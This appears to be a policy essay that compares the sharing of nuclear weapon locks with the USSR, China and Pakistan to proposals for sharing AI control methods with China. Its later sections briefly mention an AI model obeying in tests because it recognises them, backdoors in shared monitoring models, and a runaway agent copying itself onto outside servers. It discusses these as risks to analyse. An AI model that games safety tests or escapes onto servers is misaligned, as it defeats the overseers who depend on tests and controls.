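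Resistance to the locks continued after Kennedy's order. In 1974, during a dispute between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Fitting the remaining locks took another two years. In 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

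A better-known story about military resistance is harder to interpret. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that until 1977 launch crews had to check that the zeros were in place. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin 2004) objects that Blair's account confuses PALs with separate "use control systems". If Blair was right about the zeros, the story still shows how officers can install a control and then make it useless.

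The US Navy went without PALs at sea for much longer. Its submarines were harder to reach by radio than bases on land, and thieves or foreign troops were less likely to seize their weapons. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required many crew members to take part in a launch. It added a coded control to its missile submarines only in the 1990s.

The army and air force eventually accepted PALs partly because the locks gave them more freedom to move weapons. In a crisis, commanders could spread locked weapons among more bases, where they would be harder to destroy in one attack, and still control their use. This resembles the risk compensation that RAND fears from safer AI, since a safety measure made officials willing to do something they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. This doesn't mean the locks made nuclear war more likely. Dispersed weapons are less tempting targets,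 but they also pass through more hands, and a lock does not prevent every kind of accident.

### Telling the Soviet Union

Locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from firing without orders, and such an attack could destroy American cities. Between 1961 and 1963 the Kennedy administration therefore let the Soviet Union know about its locks, called permissive action links (PALs).

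The United States disclosed its nuclear locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), partly in public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a speech at the International Arms Control Symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Senator Hubert Humphrey closed the symposium by calling arms control "essentially hypothetical at this stage" (Humphrey 1962, *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament*). PALs were an exception because the United States was already installing them and could tell the Soviet Union about them without first negotiating a treaty.

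Americans also passed the idea on in person, at a meeting in Chicago and at a Pugwash conference, one of a series where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear dangers. In these conversations, a Soviet scientist could ask questions and report back without committing his government to anything. It is less clear what Soviet military leaders thought of the information once it reached Moscow.

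A general idea was probably enough because the early locks were simple. A country that could build a hydrogen bomb could build an electrical switch that opened with a four-digit code. But its engineers might not have thought of putting one on a nuclear weapon, or had reason to believe that the weapon would still be usable in a war. The American example gave Soviet engineers the idea, and they could cite it to any general who objected that locks would leave his forces helpless.

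Sharing more detail would have carried more risk. The better a lock was integrated into a weapon, the more explaining the lock might reveal about the weapon. The United States later turned down China's request for help because it feared exposing design secrets. An enemy who understood how a weapon disabled itself when tampered with might also look for ways to disable American weapons in wartime. Discussing the locks openly could embarrass allies too, since the American government had wanted the locks partly because it did not fully trust those allies with the bombs.

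A government could explain the idea of a simple lock to an enemy in a speech, but helping with more advanced locks required something closer to an alliance. In the early 1970s the United States helped France through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their work on PALs and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. This got around legal limits on handing over weapons technology, but the French still had to reveal a good deal about their work. Moscow would probably not have accepted such an arrangement in 1962.

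### Did the Soviet Union adopt them?

The Soviet Union eventually had central technical controls over at least some of its nuclear weapons. When it broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest stockpile. Ukraine physically held the weapons but could not readily use them, because they depended on electronic locks and a command system that Russia controlled. It agreed to give them up in 1994. The locks restricted Ukraine in the way American PALs were meant to restrict an ally that seized a bomb.

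However, the Ukrainian case provides little evidence about the 1960s. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union was not interested when the United States approached it about PALs, and that it never had any of its own. He wrote that it relied on people watching people who watched other people. Anatoli Gribkov, a former Soviet general, implied that the Soviet military had technical controls at some point. Other accounts say that the United States offered the technology in 1971 and that the Soviet Union developed a similar system.

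Some of this disagreement may be over what counts as a PAL. A lock inside a warhead differs from a code that prevents a missile from launching, though both let the central government prevent unauthorized use. The Soviet Union could have had PALs under a definition that includes both, but not under one that includes only warhead locks. The accounts may also describe different periods.

Even if Soviet engineers began work on locks soon after McNaughton spoke, the speech might not have been the reason. Soviet leaders had their own motives for keeping nuclear weapons away from ambitious officers, and their engineers could have thought of a coded switch themselves. Only Soviet documents from the time could show that the American disclosure changed a decision or brought it forward. Fairly strong evidence shows that Soviet weapons eventually came under central control, but there is only weak evidence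 that American help was the cause.

### Did the locks strengthen repression?

If PALs helped the Soviet leadership, they helped by protecting its monopoly on the use of nuclear weapons. A rebellious general who seized a locked warhead would have been less able to threaten the government with it. Such a seizure was a real danger in the early nuclear age. When French generals in Algeria revolted against President Charles de Gaulle in 1961, his government reportedly ordered a nuclear device there to be detonated to keep it out of their hands. A lock would have given de Gaulle another way to stop the rebels from using it.

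An autocrat would value such protection at least as much as de Gaulle did. But the locks would have done little to resolve the guardianship dilemma, in which the army a ruler needs to protect him can also overthrow him. A general staging a coup needs tanks, soldiers and control of the roads, and locking the warheads doesn't take these away from him. A lock might even have given the officers who kept the codes more influence over the ruler.

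PALs seem even less likely to have helped the Soviet state against ordinary citizens. A nuclear weapon can't find a dissident, and a government that used one against a protest would destroy its own city. In June 1962, the month of Kennedy's order, Soviet troops used ordinary firearms to kill more than 20 people during a protest by striking workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk. General Matvei Shaposhnikov had refused to send tanks against the crowd, but other forces did the shooting. A nuclear lock could not have forced him to attack or helped his superiors replace him.

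Shaposhnikov, like General Xu Qinxian in 1989, refused to act. A PAL prevents an officer from using a weapon without permission, but it can't make an unwilling officer use one. It therefore preserves the human reluctance that sometimes protects citizens, whereas an AI agent that carries out the order itself removes that protection.

Ordinary military aid is much more likely than PALs to lead to repression. Humphrey told the Ann Arbor audience that American agreements barred countries from using the arms they received to suppress freedom at home, but that this had sometimes happened anyway. A government that receives tanks to stop an invasion can also use them against a crowd, and the written agreement prevents this only if the government complies. A PAL is of little use against a crowd, whatever its recipient intends.

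The locks could still have had indirect effects. A regime that felt sure of its nuclear weapons might have worried less about foreign intervention and treated its opponents more harshly. But most of that security would have come from having the weapons, and it is unclear how much the locks added. On the other hand, if the Soviet Union really did control its weapons through layers of people watching each other, a reliable lock might have let it relax some of the surveillance of its own officers. There is no good evidence that either happened.

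A convincing test would compare how nuclear-armed autocracies treated their citizens before and after they installed locks. But very few such countries have existed, they have kept the dates secret, and repression in them rose and fell for many other reasons. Soviet repression eased greatly in the late 1980s, for example, because Mikhail Gorbachev changed the government's policies. There is therefore almost no direct evidence of how the locks affected Soviet citizens, and the case that they did little for repression rests mainly on what the locks could do.

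## What happened when China and Pakistan wanted nuclear locks?

The Soviet Union learned about American nuclear locks without asking, but China repeatedly asked the United States for help with them and never got it. Pakistan received American money and equipment for guarding its weapons, but no locks. These two cases are closer than the Soviet one to the choice the United States now faces with AI. China's leaders had recently used the army against protesters, and Pakistan's had taken power in a coup, so American officials had good reason to ask whether locks would help such rulers stay in power.

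### An early request

China had trouble controlling its nuclear weapons long before 1989. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) describes how disorder reached the nuclear programme during the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent campaign against supposed enemies inside the party and state. In 1966 the main research centre split into two factions. That October the new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, in a test that some people consider unauthorised. Around December the party boss of Xinjiang apparently hinted that he might seize the Lop Nur nuclear test site in his region. A coded lock might have stopped him from using any bombs he found there, but it would not have prevented the missile test if the missile force's commanders had the code.

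China asked for American nuclear locks in 1982, according to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and knew many of the people involved. The Chinese made their request to Harold Agnew, a physicist and former Los Alamos director who had left for private business and was the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. When Agnew passed on the request, officials at the Department of Energy, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted.

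The legal argument looks weak in China's case. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to help non-nuclear countries make nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear power because it exploded a device in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The treaty also forbids giving anyone control of a nuclear weapon, but providing a lock for a Chinese bomb would not do that. American law separately restricted sharing weapons information, so the officials may still have had some legal basis for refusing.

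### What Tiananmen added

The requests became more insistent after the 1989 crackdown. Danny Stillman, who ran the Los Alamos division that analysed foreign nuclear programmes, made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999, and his hosts showed him nearly all their secret weapons facilities. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001), a Washington Post article, reports that from his first visit they asked him to press American officials for PALs. "Every trip, they asked for that," Stillman said. They wanted an older version of the technology, which they said would make Chinese bombs safer without endangering American ones.

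The claim about China's motive also comes from Coll's article. The Chinese told their visitors that splits in the military during the Tiananmen crisis had shown them the danger of someone taking unauthorised control of nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, later described the worry as one about the army's loyalty in another uprising, which goes somewhat further than Coll does. A lock helps if the army divides into hostile camps and one of them gets hold of some bombs, but not if officers refuse to march on a crowd, as General Xu Qinxian did.

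The evidence for even the narrower version of the motive is thin. Coll does not name any Chinese scientist who gave this explanation, and the passage around it relies on Stillman, so it is probably one American's memory of what his hosts told him. Stillman certainly had access, since the CIA objected to about 15% of his memoir, saying it contained classified information (Federation of American Scientists, 2008). But his hosts may not have told him the truth. China was trying to rebuild ties that the massacre had broken, and its scientists had good reason to give a motive that would alarm Americans into helping.

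The 1982 request shows that Tiananmen did not create China's interest in locks, although it may have made it more urgent. Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official in the Clinton administration, told Coll that he thought the Chinese "truly were interested in what they called positive control", which roughly means that nobody can use a weapon without an order. He is a second witness to China's sincerity, but his account doesn't show that Tiananmen was the reason for its interest.

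### How the exchange ended

China did not get American locks, but accounts differ on whether Washington refused the request. Campbell remembered "a big debate" in Washington about how far to go. Coll writes that the authorities eventually declined. In Ding's account, the request was still unresolved when relations between the two countries' laboratories collapsed in 1999. Coll and Ding may both be right, because an agency can refuse to recommend something without anyone at the top ruling on it.

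Chinese weapons lacked more than locks. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues judged that China had designed its bombs mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The bombs apparently lacked *one-point safety*, the property that a weapon will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. A lock would not have fixed this, because a truck fire could still have caused a disaster even if nobody had tried to arm the bomb.

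Hecker wanted the two countries' weapons scientists to work together on such problems after building trust through ordinary research. In July 1994 the State Department approved exchanges between the laboratories but limited them to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, so work on weapons safety, the subject closest to locks, was deferred. A committee from six parts of the government oversaw the exchanges. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and about what China might be passing to Pakistan and North Korea. The programme peaked in June 1998 with a demonstration in Beijing of how to guard and account for nuclear material.

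The American and Chinese weapons laboratories never got to work on nuclear locks. In early 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, allegations that China had stolen the design of the W88, America's newest nuclear warhead, became a public scandal. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that Chinese spies had obtained secrets, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also pointed out that contact between the laboratories could be valuable for safety and for command and control. Congress ignored this point. American agencies discouraged further contact with the Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government cut it off for several years.

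An attempt to revive the exchange in the mid-2000s failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted it to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, persuaded his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

China may have got its locks from Russia. Coll reports that by the mid-1990s it had turned to Russia for PAL technology, and the 1994 Los Alamos paper includes a guess that Russia might have helped. Hecker later searched Russian publications and found a great deal of cooperation between the two countries' weapons institutes, mostly on weapons science and little on security. If the reports about Russia are right, American restraint protected American secrets and delayed China by a few years, but did not keep the Chinese leadership from having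 locked weapons.

### Pakistan and the hidden switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government, so helping Pakistan control its arsenal then meant helping a military ruler. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that Islamist militants, or officers who sympathised with them, might get hold of a bomb.

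The Bush administration responded with a secret programme that spent almost $100 million over about six years, David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material, and training for Pakistani staff. The administration also debated sharing PALs, but decided that the law prevented it. The NPT was a much more serious obstacle than it had been with China, because under the treaty's definition Pakistan can't be a nuclear power, whatever weapons it has.

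The Pakistanis also had doubts, suspecting that American locks might contain a secret switch that would let the United States turn off their weapons. The suspicion was reasonable. The better PALs are designed to be able to disable a weapon, and a Pakistani engineer would have had no easy way to check that only Pakistani codes could trigger this. Full design drawings might have reassured him, but they would also have taught him much about American weapons. The problem would have existed even if both sides had acted in good faith and Pakistan had been friendlier.

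Pakistani officials have since said that Pakistan developed coded locks itself. Outsiders can't easily verify this, but it is plausible, since the basic device is well within the ability of a country that can build a bomb.

In Pakistan, the locks would have strengthened the senior generals, because they would have controlled the codes. Sokolski and Tertrais note that few people doubt the military would have the final say, even when the prime minister chairs the body responsible for nuclear weapons. A lock would have protected the generals from a rebellious colonel, but it would not have helped an elected prime minister resist generals who had never needed nuclear weapons to remove a government.

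### Why the United States held back

The recorded objections to sharing locks with the two countries were these:

- An American lock, or detailed advice about fitting one, could expose secrets about American weapons.
- Helping could cause a political backlash at home. After the Tiananmen massacre Congress imposed sanctions on China, and after the Cox report any nuclear cooperation with Beijing looked suspicious.
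- Help could look like approval of proliferation. This applied especially to Pakistan, which would have received sophisticated technology soon after it defied the world by testing.
- A government with locked weapons might keep them at higher readiness.

The last objection is a case of risk compensation. Pakistan was widely thought to store its warheads in pieces, apart from its missiles, so a thief would have needed to find several sites and know how to assemble the parts. With locks, the generals might have decided it was safe to keep complete weapons near the border with India, ready for use.

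Some invented numbers show how locks could make matters worse, and how easily they could make matters better. Suppose Pakistan has 50 weapons, and that the yearly chance of someone stealing a given weapon and using it depends on how Pakistan keeps it:

| How Pakistan keeps its weapons | Chance for each weapon | Chance for all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces, without locks | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Assembled, with locks | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1% |
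| Assembled, without locks | 1 in 5,000 | 1% |

An assembled weapon with a lock is still twice as dangerous as one in pieces, so the locks doubled the risk if they caused Pakistan to assemble weapons it would otherwise have left in pieces. If Pakistan was going to assemble them anyway, for example because of a crisis with India, the locks cut the risk by 90%. Let *p* be the chance that Pakistan would have assembled them without locks. The risk without locks is then 0.05% × (1 − *p*) + 1% × *p*, which exceeds the 0.1% risk from assembled weapons with locks once *p* is above about 5%. On these figures, the locks are worth providing even if there is only a modest chance that Pakistan would have assembled the weapons without them.

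The sum counts only theft and unauthorised use. Keeping weapons assembled also gives India and Pakistan less time to step back from a war, and a lock cannot stop a launch that the generals have ordered. An official most worried about a deliberate war between the two countries could therefore object to locks even if *p* were 50%.

China's later history does not show whether locks lead a country to keep its weapons more ready for use. Its force has since grown to perhaps 600 warheads, and Hecker describes it as becoming more flexible and more ready for use. But China also became far richer in those years and more worried about American power. Nobody has shown that confidence in its locks, if it has them, contributed to these changes.

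### Did anyone object that locks would protect a repressive leadership?

In the four recorded objections, officials worried about what the locks would reveal, how the help would look, and what the recipient might do with its missiles. None of the objections was about repression, and the published accounts give no sign that anyone in Washington opposed the locks because they would make the Chinese Communist Party or Pakistan's generals harder to remove.

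The objection about sanctions comes closest, but it is different. Someone may want to punish a government that has just killed its own citizens, or to avoid embarrassment, and so refuse to cooperate with it even while believing that the item on offer would do those citizens no harm. The sanctions that Congress wrote into law in early 1990 show the difference fairly clearly. They suspended nuclear cooperation with China and, in a separate provision, exports of police equipment. American lawmakers therefore had a category for goods directly useful for repression, but nobody seems to have thought that nuclear locks belonged in it.

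It is a little surprising that the question did not come up. If Stillman remembered correctly, his hosts told the Americans that they wanted locks because of a political crisis in which the party had ordered soldiers to shoot civilians. A sceptic could have replied that the United States had no interest in making the party feel safer in the next such crisis.

Officials may not have mentioned repression because they concluded, sensibly, that a lock on a bomb does nothing to a protester. They may not have needed another argument, since the existing ones were enough to block the request. Or someone may have raised the worry in a document that is still secret, as many records of the debate presumably are. The published record can't rule that out, but the worry was not prominent enough to appear among the reasons that officials and historians later gave.

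The officials' silence about repression is weak evidence about AI, which affects repression a great deal. They may have ignored the subject because nuclear locks barely affect it.

### Ding's explanation

The United States told the Soviet Union about its nuclear locks at the height of the Cold War but withheld them from China in the 1990s, when relations were much better, so hostility alone cannot explain the difference. Ding offers an explanation in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which compares four cases in which the United States considered helping another country with nuclear safety or security.

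He argues that the help a recipient needs depends on how complex the technology is. A general description is enough for simple technology, such as the early PALs, but with complex technology the recipient's engineers need practical help from people who have made it work. Those people have to know what they may share and what they must withhold, and to judge whether the other side's questions are innocent. They can do that only if they have dealt with the recipient's engineers for years. So rivals tend to share complex safety technology only when their engineers already trust one another.

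| Recipient | What was on offer | Ties between the engineers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a simple lock | Few | The United States shared it |
| Russia, from the 1990s | Protection for warheads and nuclear material | Extensive | The United States helped on a large scale |
| China, 1990s | PALs | Growing, then broken off | China got no locks |
| Pakistan, after 1998 | PALs | Weak | Pakistan got simpler equipment and training |

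Much of this fits what participants remember. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992. According to Hecker, they worked as equals and achieved far more than the Americans and Chinese did. RAND draws a similar lesson for AI, that contact between experts now may decide whether governments can cooperate later. Even the older technology that the Chinese asked for would have needed some trust. They already knew such locks existed and wanted help fitting them, which would have meant discussing how Chinese warheads work.

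However, there are only four cases, and they differ in many other ways. Russia in the 1990s was poor and disordered, and the United States feared that Russian weapons would be stolen. China was stable by then, and Pakistan was outside the NPT. Any of these facts could explain much of the table without Ding's theory.

The Chinese case also suggests that politics decided how much trust the engineers could build. Hecker says the scientists on both sides got on very well. Chinese weapons designers had visited Los Alamos, Americans had toured the most secret sites in China, and a Chinese colleague told Hecker at the end of one visit that they had finished the introduction to a paper they were writing together. Then the State Department narrowed the programme, and the Americans lost those connections. If Washington's fear of spying both weakened the ties and blocked the transfer of the locks, the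 weak ties were more a symptom of that fear than a cause of the failure to share. Hecker championed the exchange and blames the government for its failure, so he is not a neutral witness. Even so, Ding's theory requires engineers' ties to matter independently of what their governments want, and in China they had little chance to.

### A "Permissive Action Link for AI"

Several American officials have treated the locks as a model for AI. Jason Matheny, a former White House technology official who became president of RAND in 2022, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", and so has the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021. The two calls are not quite independent, because Matheny was a member of the commission. The locks are an attractive model because they are the best-known example of a safety technology that a country wanted its enemy to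 have.

Taken literally, the phrase describes something like an armed drone that can't fire until it receives a code from headquarters. That would be a PAL on a different weapon, and most of what is true of nuclear locks would apply to it. But people also use the comparison for the much wider aim of keeping advanced AI under human control, where it only partly holds.

AI control most resembles a nuclear lock in that it can shift power to the top of a hierarchy. If the central government in Beijing can decide which instructions a police model accepts, a county chief can no longer use the model against his rivals, just as a garrison commander can't use a bomb without the code. Both kinds of control protect leaders from their subordinates. They also benefit foreigners, whom a rogue colonel or a runaway AI agent might harm. China's request for PALs is good evidence that an autocracy will want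 control for its own reasons.

Nuclear locks probably did little to strengthen repression, but for reasons that don't apply to AI. China has never used a nuclear weapon, and its leaders hope never to, so even a lock that works perfectly has no visible effect on an ordinary day. Chinese police and censors use AI every day, so any improvement in how well it obeys affects people every day, including those who have done no more than write a petition. An obedient AI agent can also replace a police officer who is reluctant to follow orders, which a lock cannot do.

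Another difference is that AI controls are often harder to separate from the system they control. The first PALs were add-ons, and neither they nor the later built-in locks made a bomb more powerful. In AI, much of the control comes from the same training that makes the system useful. RLHF, for example, turns a model that only continues a text into one that does what a user asks, so sharing this way of making a model obedient also shares a way of making it more useful. For this reason, RAND warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also advance its capabilities. Some AI controls are more like add-ons, such as software that holds an agent's actions until a person approves them, and the nuclear comparison suits these better.

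American officials could withhold PALs because the designs were secret. Much of the research on controlling AI is already public, and Chinese laboratories contribute to it, so the United States risks less by discussing it and has less to withhold. Withholding PALs may have achieved little anyway, if China got help from Russia and Pakistan built its own. Refusing to share AI control methods could probably only slow China down, except where American companies have unpublished methods that work much better.

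Even if American supervising software were published, a Chinese company that received it would wonder whether it contained a backdoor, as Pakistan did with American locks. Chinese engineers could read ordinary code, whereas Pakistani engineers could not have inspected a sealed lock. But many supervising tools are themselves AI models, and reading a model's billions of numbers will not show whether a secret signal would change its behavior. China would have good reason to refuse such a tool or to use it only on unimportant systems. It would be more willing to build its own version from a published method.

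Finally, it is easier to know whether a nuclear lock works than whether an AI system will obey. Engineers can enter wrong codes and see whether the weapon stays unarmed, and a lock that passes once will very probably pass again. An AI system may obey in a test because it recognises the test, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often appeared to do. This makes risk compensation more dangerous than it was with Pakistan's missiles. A general who assembles his weapons because he trusts a good lock is relying on something engineers have checked, but if he puts an AI agent in command of a drone fleet because it passed its safety tests, those tests may not show whether it will obey in the field.

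## Which kinds of help add much to safety and little to repression?

If China would soon have worked out a control technique anyway, getting it from abroad does little extra good or harm. The value of any help therefore depends partly on what would have happened without it.

### How much outside help changes

China's rulers want obedient AI for their own reasons. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that a 2024 Communist Party resolution promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word for safety also means security, so the promise could cover threats to the Party as well as accidents. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents line by line, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category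 of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations and used texts that each side had written mainly for its own public, so the agreement is better evidence of what Chinese officials want than a joint statement would be. However, a company can publish a careful safety policy and ignore it.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) suggests a further motive. Governments keep people in line partly by threatening to punish them, but such threats don't deter an AI agent, so it could work against the regime. The paper predicts that autocracies will fail to align such agents at all. If so, foreign help with obedience would fail too. But that forecast is sweeping, and in Fangcun's tests DeepSeek's model usually obeyed a plain instruction to allow shutdown.

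China also has people who can do the research. It has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. In 2024 a first group of 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under the industry ministry. RAND judged in January 2025 that the United States was clearly ahead in technical safety. GLM-5.2's later resistance to hijacking suggests the gap has narrowed in at least one area.

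The basic methods are public, but papers seldom describe the experiments that failed, the instructions that confused the raters, or the early signs that a model had begun to cheat on its task. An engineer with experience training such models can quickly tell a colleague which approaches to abandon. American scientists once gave their French counterparts similar help, telling them when the French work on nuclear locks was going wrong. If Ding is right that complex safety technology spreads mainly through contact between engineers, this know-how probably matters more for supervising advanced agents than for making a chatbot avoid the subject of Tiananmen. Nobody seems to have measured how long Chinese teams would take to acquire it alone.

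Withholding a technique may only delay China, though RAND thinks the months gained could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. If a Chinese laboratory would take 14 months to find a reliable way to supervise its AI agents, and American advice would cut this to five, the advice would make a difference for nine months. After that, Chinese agents would be about as obedient as they would have been without it, although an accident or an arrest during those months may have lasting effects.

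Sharing a technique that China would get within months anyway adds little to repression, but it also adds little to safety unless those months are unusually dangerous. They might be if, for example, a Chinese laboratory were about to build a system that it couldn't stop.

China has no substitute for some kinds of help. If an American agent escaped and began copying itself onto servers in Shenzhen, Chinese engineers could not learn from published research what the agent's developer knew about stopping it. China also can't make a mutual agreement by itself. Warnings and agreements may therefore add more to safety than a training method would, even though they transfer much less technical knowledge.

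### What the Oxford-led study compared

The most systematic comparison of forms of technical cooperation comes from Bucknall and colleagues, an Oxford-led group of 22 researchers, who published it in April 2025. They considered four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It might help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
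- It might expose other secrets. A joint study of how AI could attack power stations, for example, might reveal how a country protects them.
- It might give a partner an opportunity to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of work against these risks. *Verification* means checking claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. *Protocols* are written procedures and standards. *Infrastructure* includes shared computers and testing software. *Evaluations* test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

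| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

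Bucknall and colleagues concluded that protocols and verification may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation between rivals, though they didn't rule out the other two areas they considered. Protocols did best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification did well because checking a claim about a system usually doesn't improve the system.

The ratings are preliminary judgments and cover only risks. The researchers left the specific benefits of each area to future work, so a protocol that everyone ignored could get the best possible score. The four risks also don't include repression. The examples of harm include tampering and the misuse of shared computers, which could be stretched to cover a police force that borrowed a research cluster, but the researchers are mainly concerned with what a rival might do to its partner.

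Adding repression as a fifth risk would probably leave protocols and verification ahead, but it would change how projects within each area compare. Infrastructure includes systems that supervise AI while it runs. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly testing these supervisors is less risky than jointly testing models, because it is less likely to advance a rival's strategic capabilities. But a police force that wanted to use agents would benefit from knowing which supervisor worked. Verification includes ways to mark text and images as AI-generated. Police would learn little from a mark that shows only that a picture was made by a machine, but a record linking the picture to a user's account could lead them to someone who mocked the president.

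### Comparing the forms of help

If a cell in the table below names a source, the judgment comes from that source. The other judgments, including almost all of those in the repression column, are inferences from how each form of help works and from the evidence about Chinese models.

| Form of help | Safety gain for other countries | Use to a censor or security service | Chance of advancing the rival's AI |
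|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | High in a fast-moving accident | Very low: a warning carries facts, not a method | Low (RAND) |
| Agreed limits on AI in nuclear command | Possibly very high, but hard to check | None | None |
| Risk management procedures | Moderate, if companies follow them | Low, unless they treat dissent as a risk | Low (RAND; Bucknall and colleagues) |
| Tests for weapons knowledge | High, especially before a developer publishes a model | Very low | Low to moderate (Bucknall and colleagues) |
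| Protection of models against theft | Low for published models, higher for secret ones | Low to moderate: it could also protect police systems | Low for general standards (Bucknall and colleagues) |
| Verification methods | High if governments agree on limits that need checking | Low for computing power, higher for tracing content | Low (Bucknall and colleagues) |
| Interpretability research | Uncertain, possibly high | Moderate: it could reveal a system's hidden loyalties | Moderate: it has inspired more efficient designs (RAND) |
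| Training methods for obedience | High for accidents that nobody ordered | High: RLHF can teach Party ideology (RAND) | High: the same training makes models more useful |

Incident warnings seem to offer the best trade-off between improving safety and aiding repression, provided that the two governments define an incident narrowly. If they adopted a definition as broad as the list of risks in China's safety standard, a chatbot that criticised Xi could count as an incident, and the United States would appear to agree. A definition limited to events such as unauthorised break-ins and loss of control would avoid this. The United States may also be able to learn from China, since RAND notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

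Limits on AI in nuclear command don't help the police repress dissidents, because decisions to launch missiles play no part in policing. The limits' safety benefit is weaker because neither country can easily inspect the other's command system to see whether software has taken over part of a decision that the 2024 statement reserved for people.

Risk management procedures include *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise not to publish the weights of any model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. RAND considers such non-technical topics safer to discuss than training methods, but warns that some of them could still encourage China to deploy AI more boldly.

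Tests for weapons knowledge need more care because a developer could use them to train a model in the skills they measure. RAND gives the example of a test of cyberattack skills. Bucknall and colleagues add that testers often use special techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and that these can improve the model in ordinary use too. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and developers now build the instruction into some products. The United States could reduce the danger by sharing results instead of questions, or by running the tests in a secure system that keeps the questions hidden, and neither approach would help the police find a petitioner.

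Protection against theft does little for Chinese models that anyone can download. It would matter more if Chinese companies kept their strongest models secret, because criminals would then have to steal them. Good security might also make it harder for a runaway model to copy itself to computers outside the company. But it would also make it harder for a whistleblower to leak a police model, or for a foreign intelligence service to find out what the model did. The two countries could agree on general security standards without describing their own defences, as countries already do for encryption.

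Interpretability research, which studies how models work, is harder to judge because it is further from practical use. A reliable way to detect that a model was planning to deceive its operator would be among the most valuable safety tools to share, and a dictator would want it for the same reason. RAND also worries that this research could particularly help Chinese developers who can't buy the best American chips, because it has occasionally led to designs that need less computing power without being any safer.

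Training methods for obedience are the hardest choice, because the obedience that makes an AI safer also makes it more useful for repression. A method that stops an agent in Hangzhou from attacking a server in Singapore would also help a police agent in Hangzhou follow its orders without mistakes. Offering warnings or weapons tests instead avoids this problem, but neither makes a disobedient agent obey.

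### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some legal scholars propose training AI agents to be loyal to their operators only within the law (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025). Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. An agent without this limit, which they call an "AI henchman", would break the law whenever that served its operator.

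O'Keefe and colleagues start from the ways the law restrains human officials. An officer who abuses a prisoner may fear prison or a lawsuit, but an AI agent does not. They imagine an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard. Going without the medicine permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue a human warden, but if an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, he may have nobody to sue, because the relevant law applies only to persons and the state is immune.

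*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law. AI that simply does what its operator wants would not be bound by that rule. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has written that perfect alignment techniques could give the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un AI that faithfully helped him crush dissidents.

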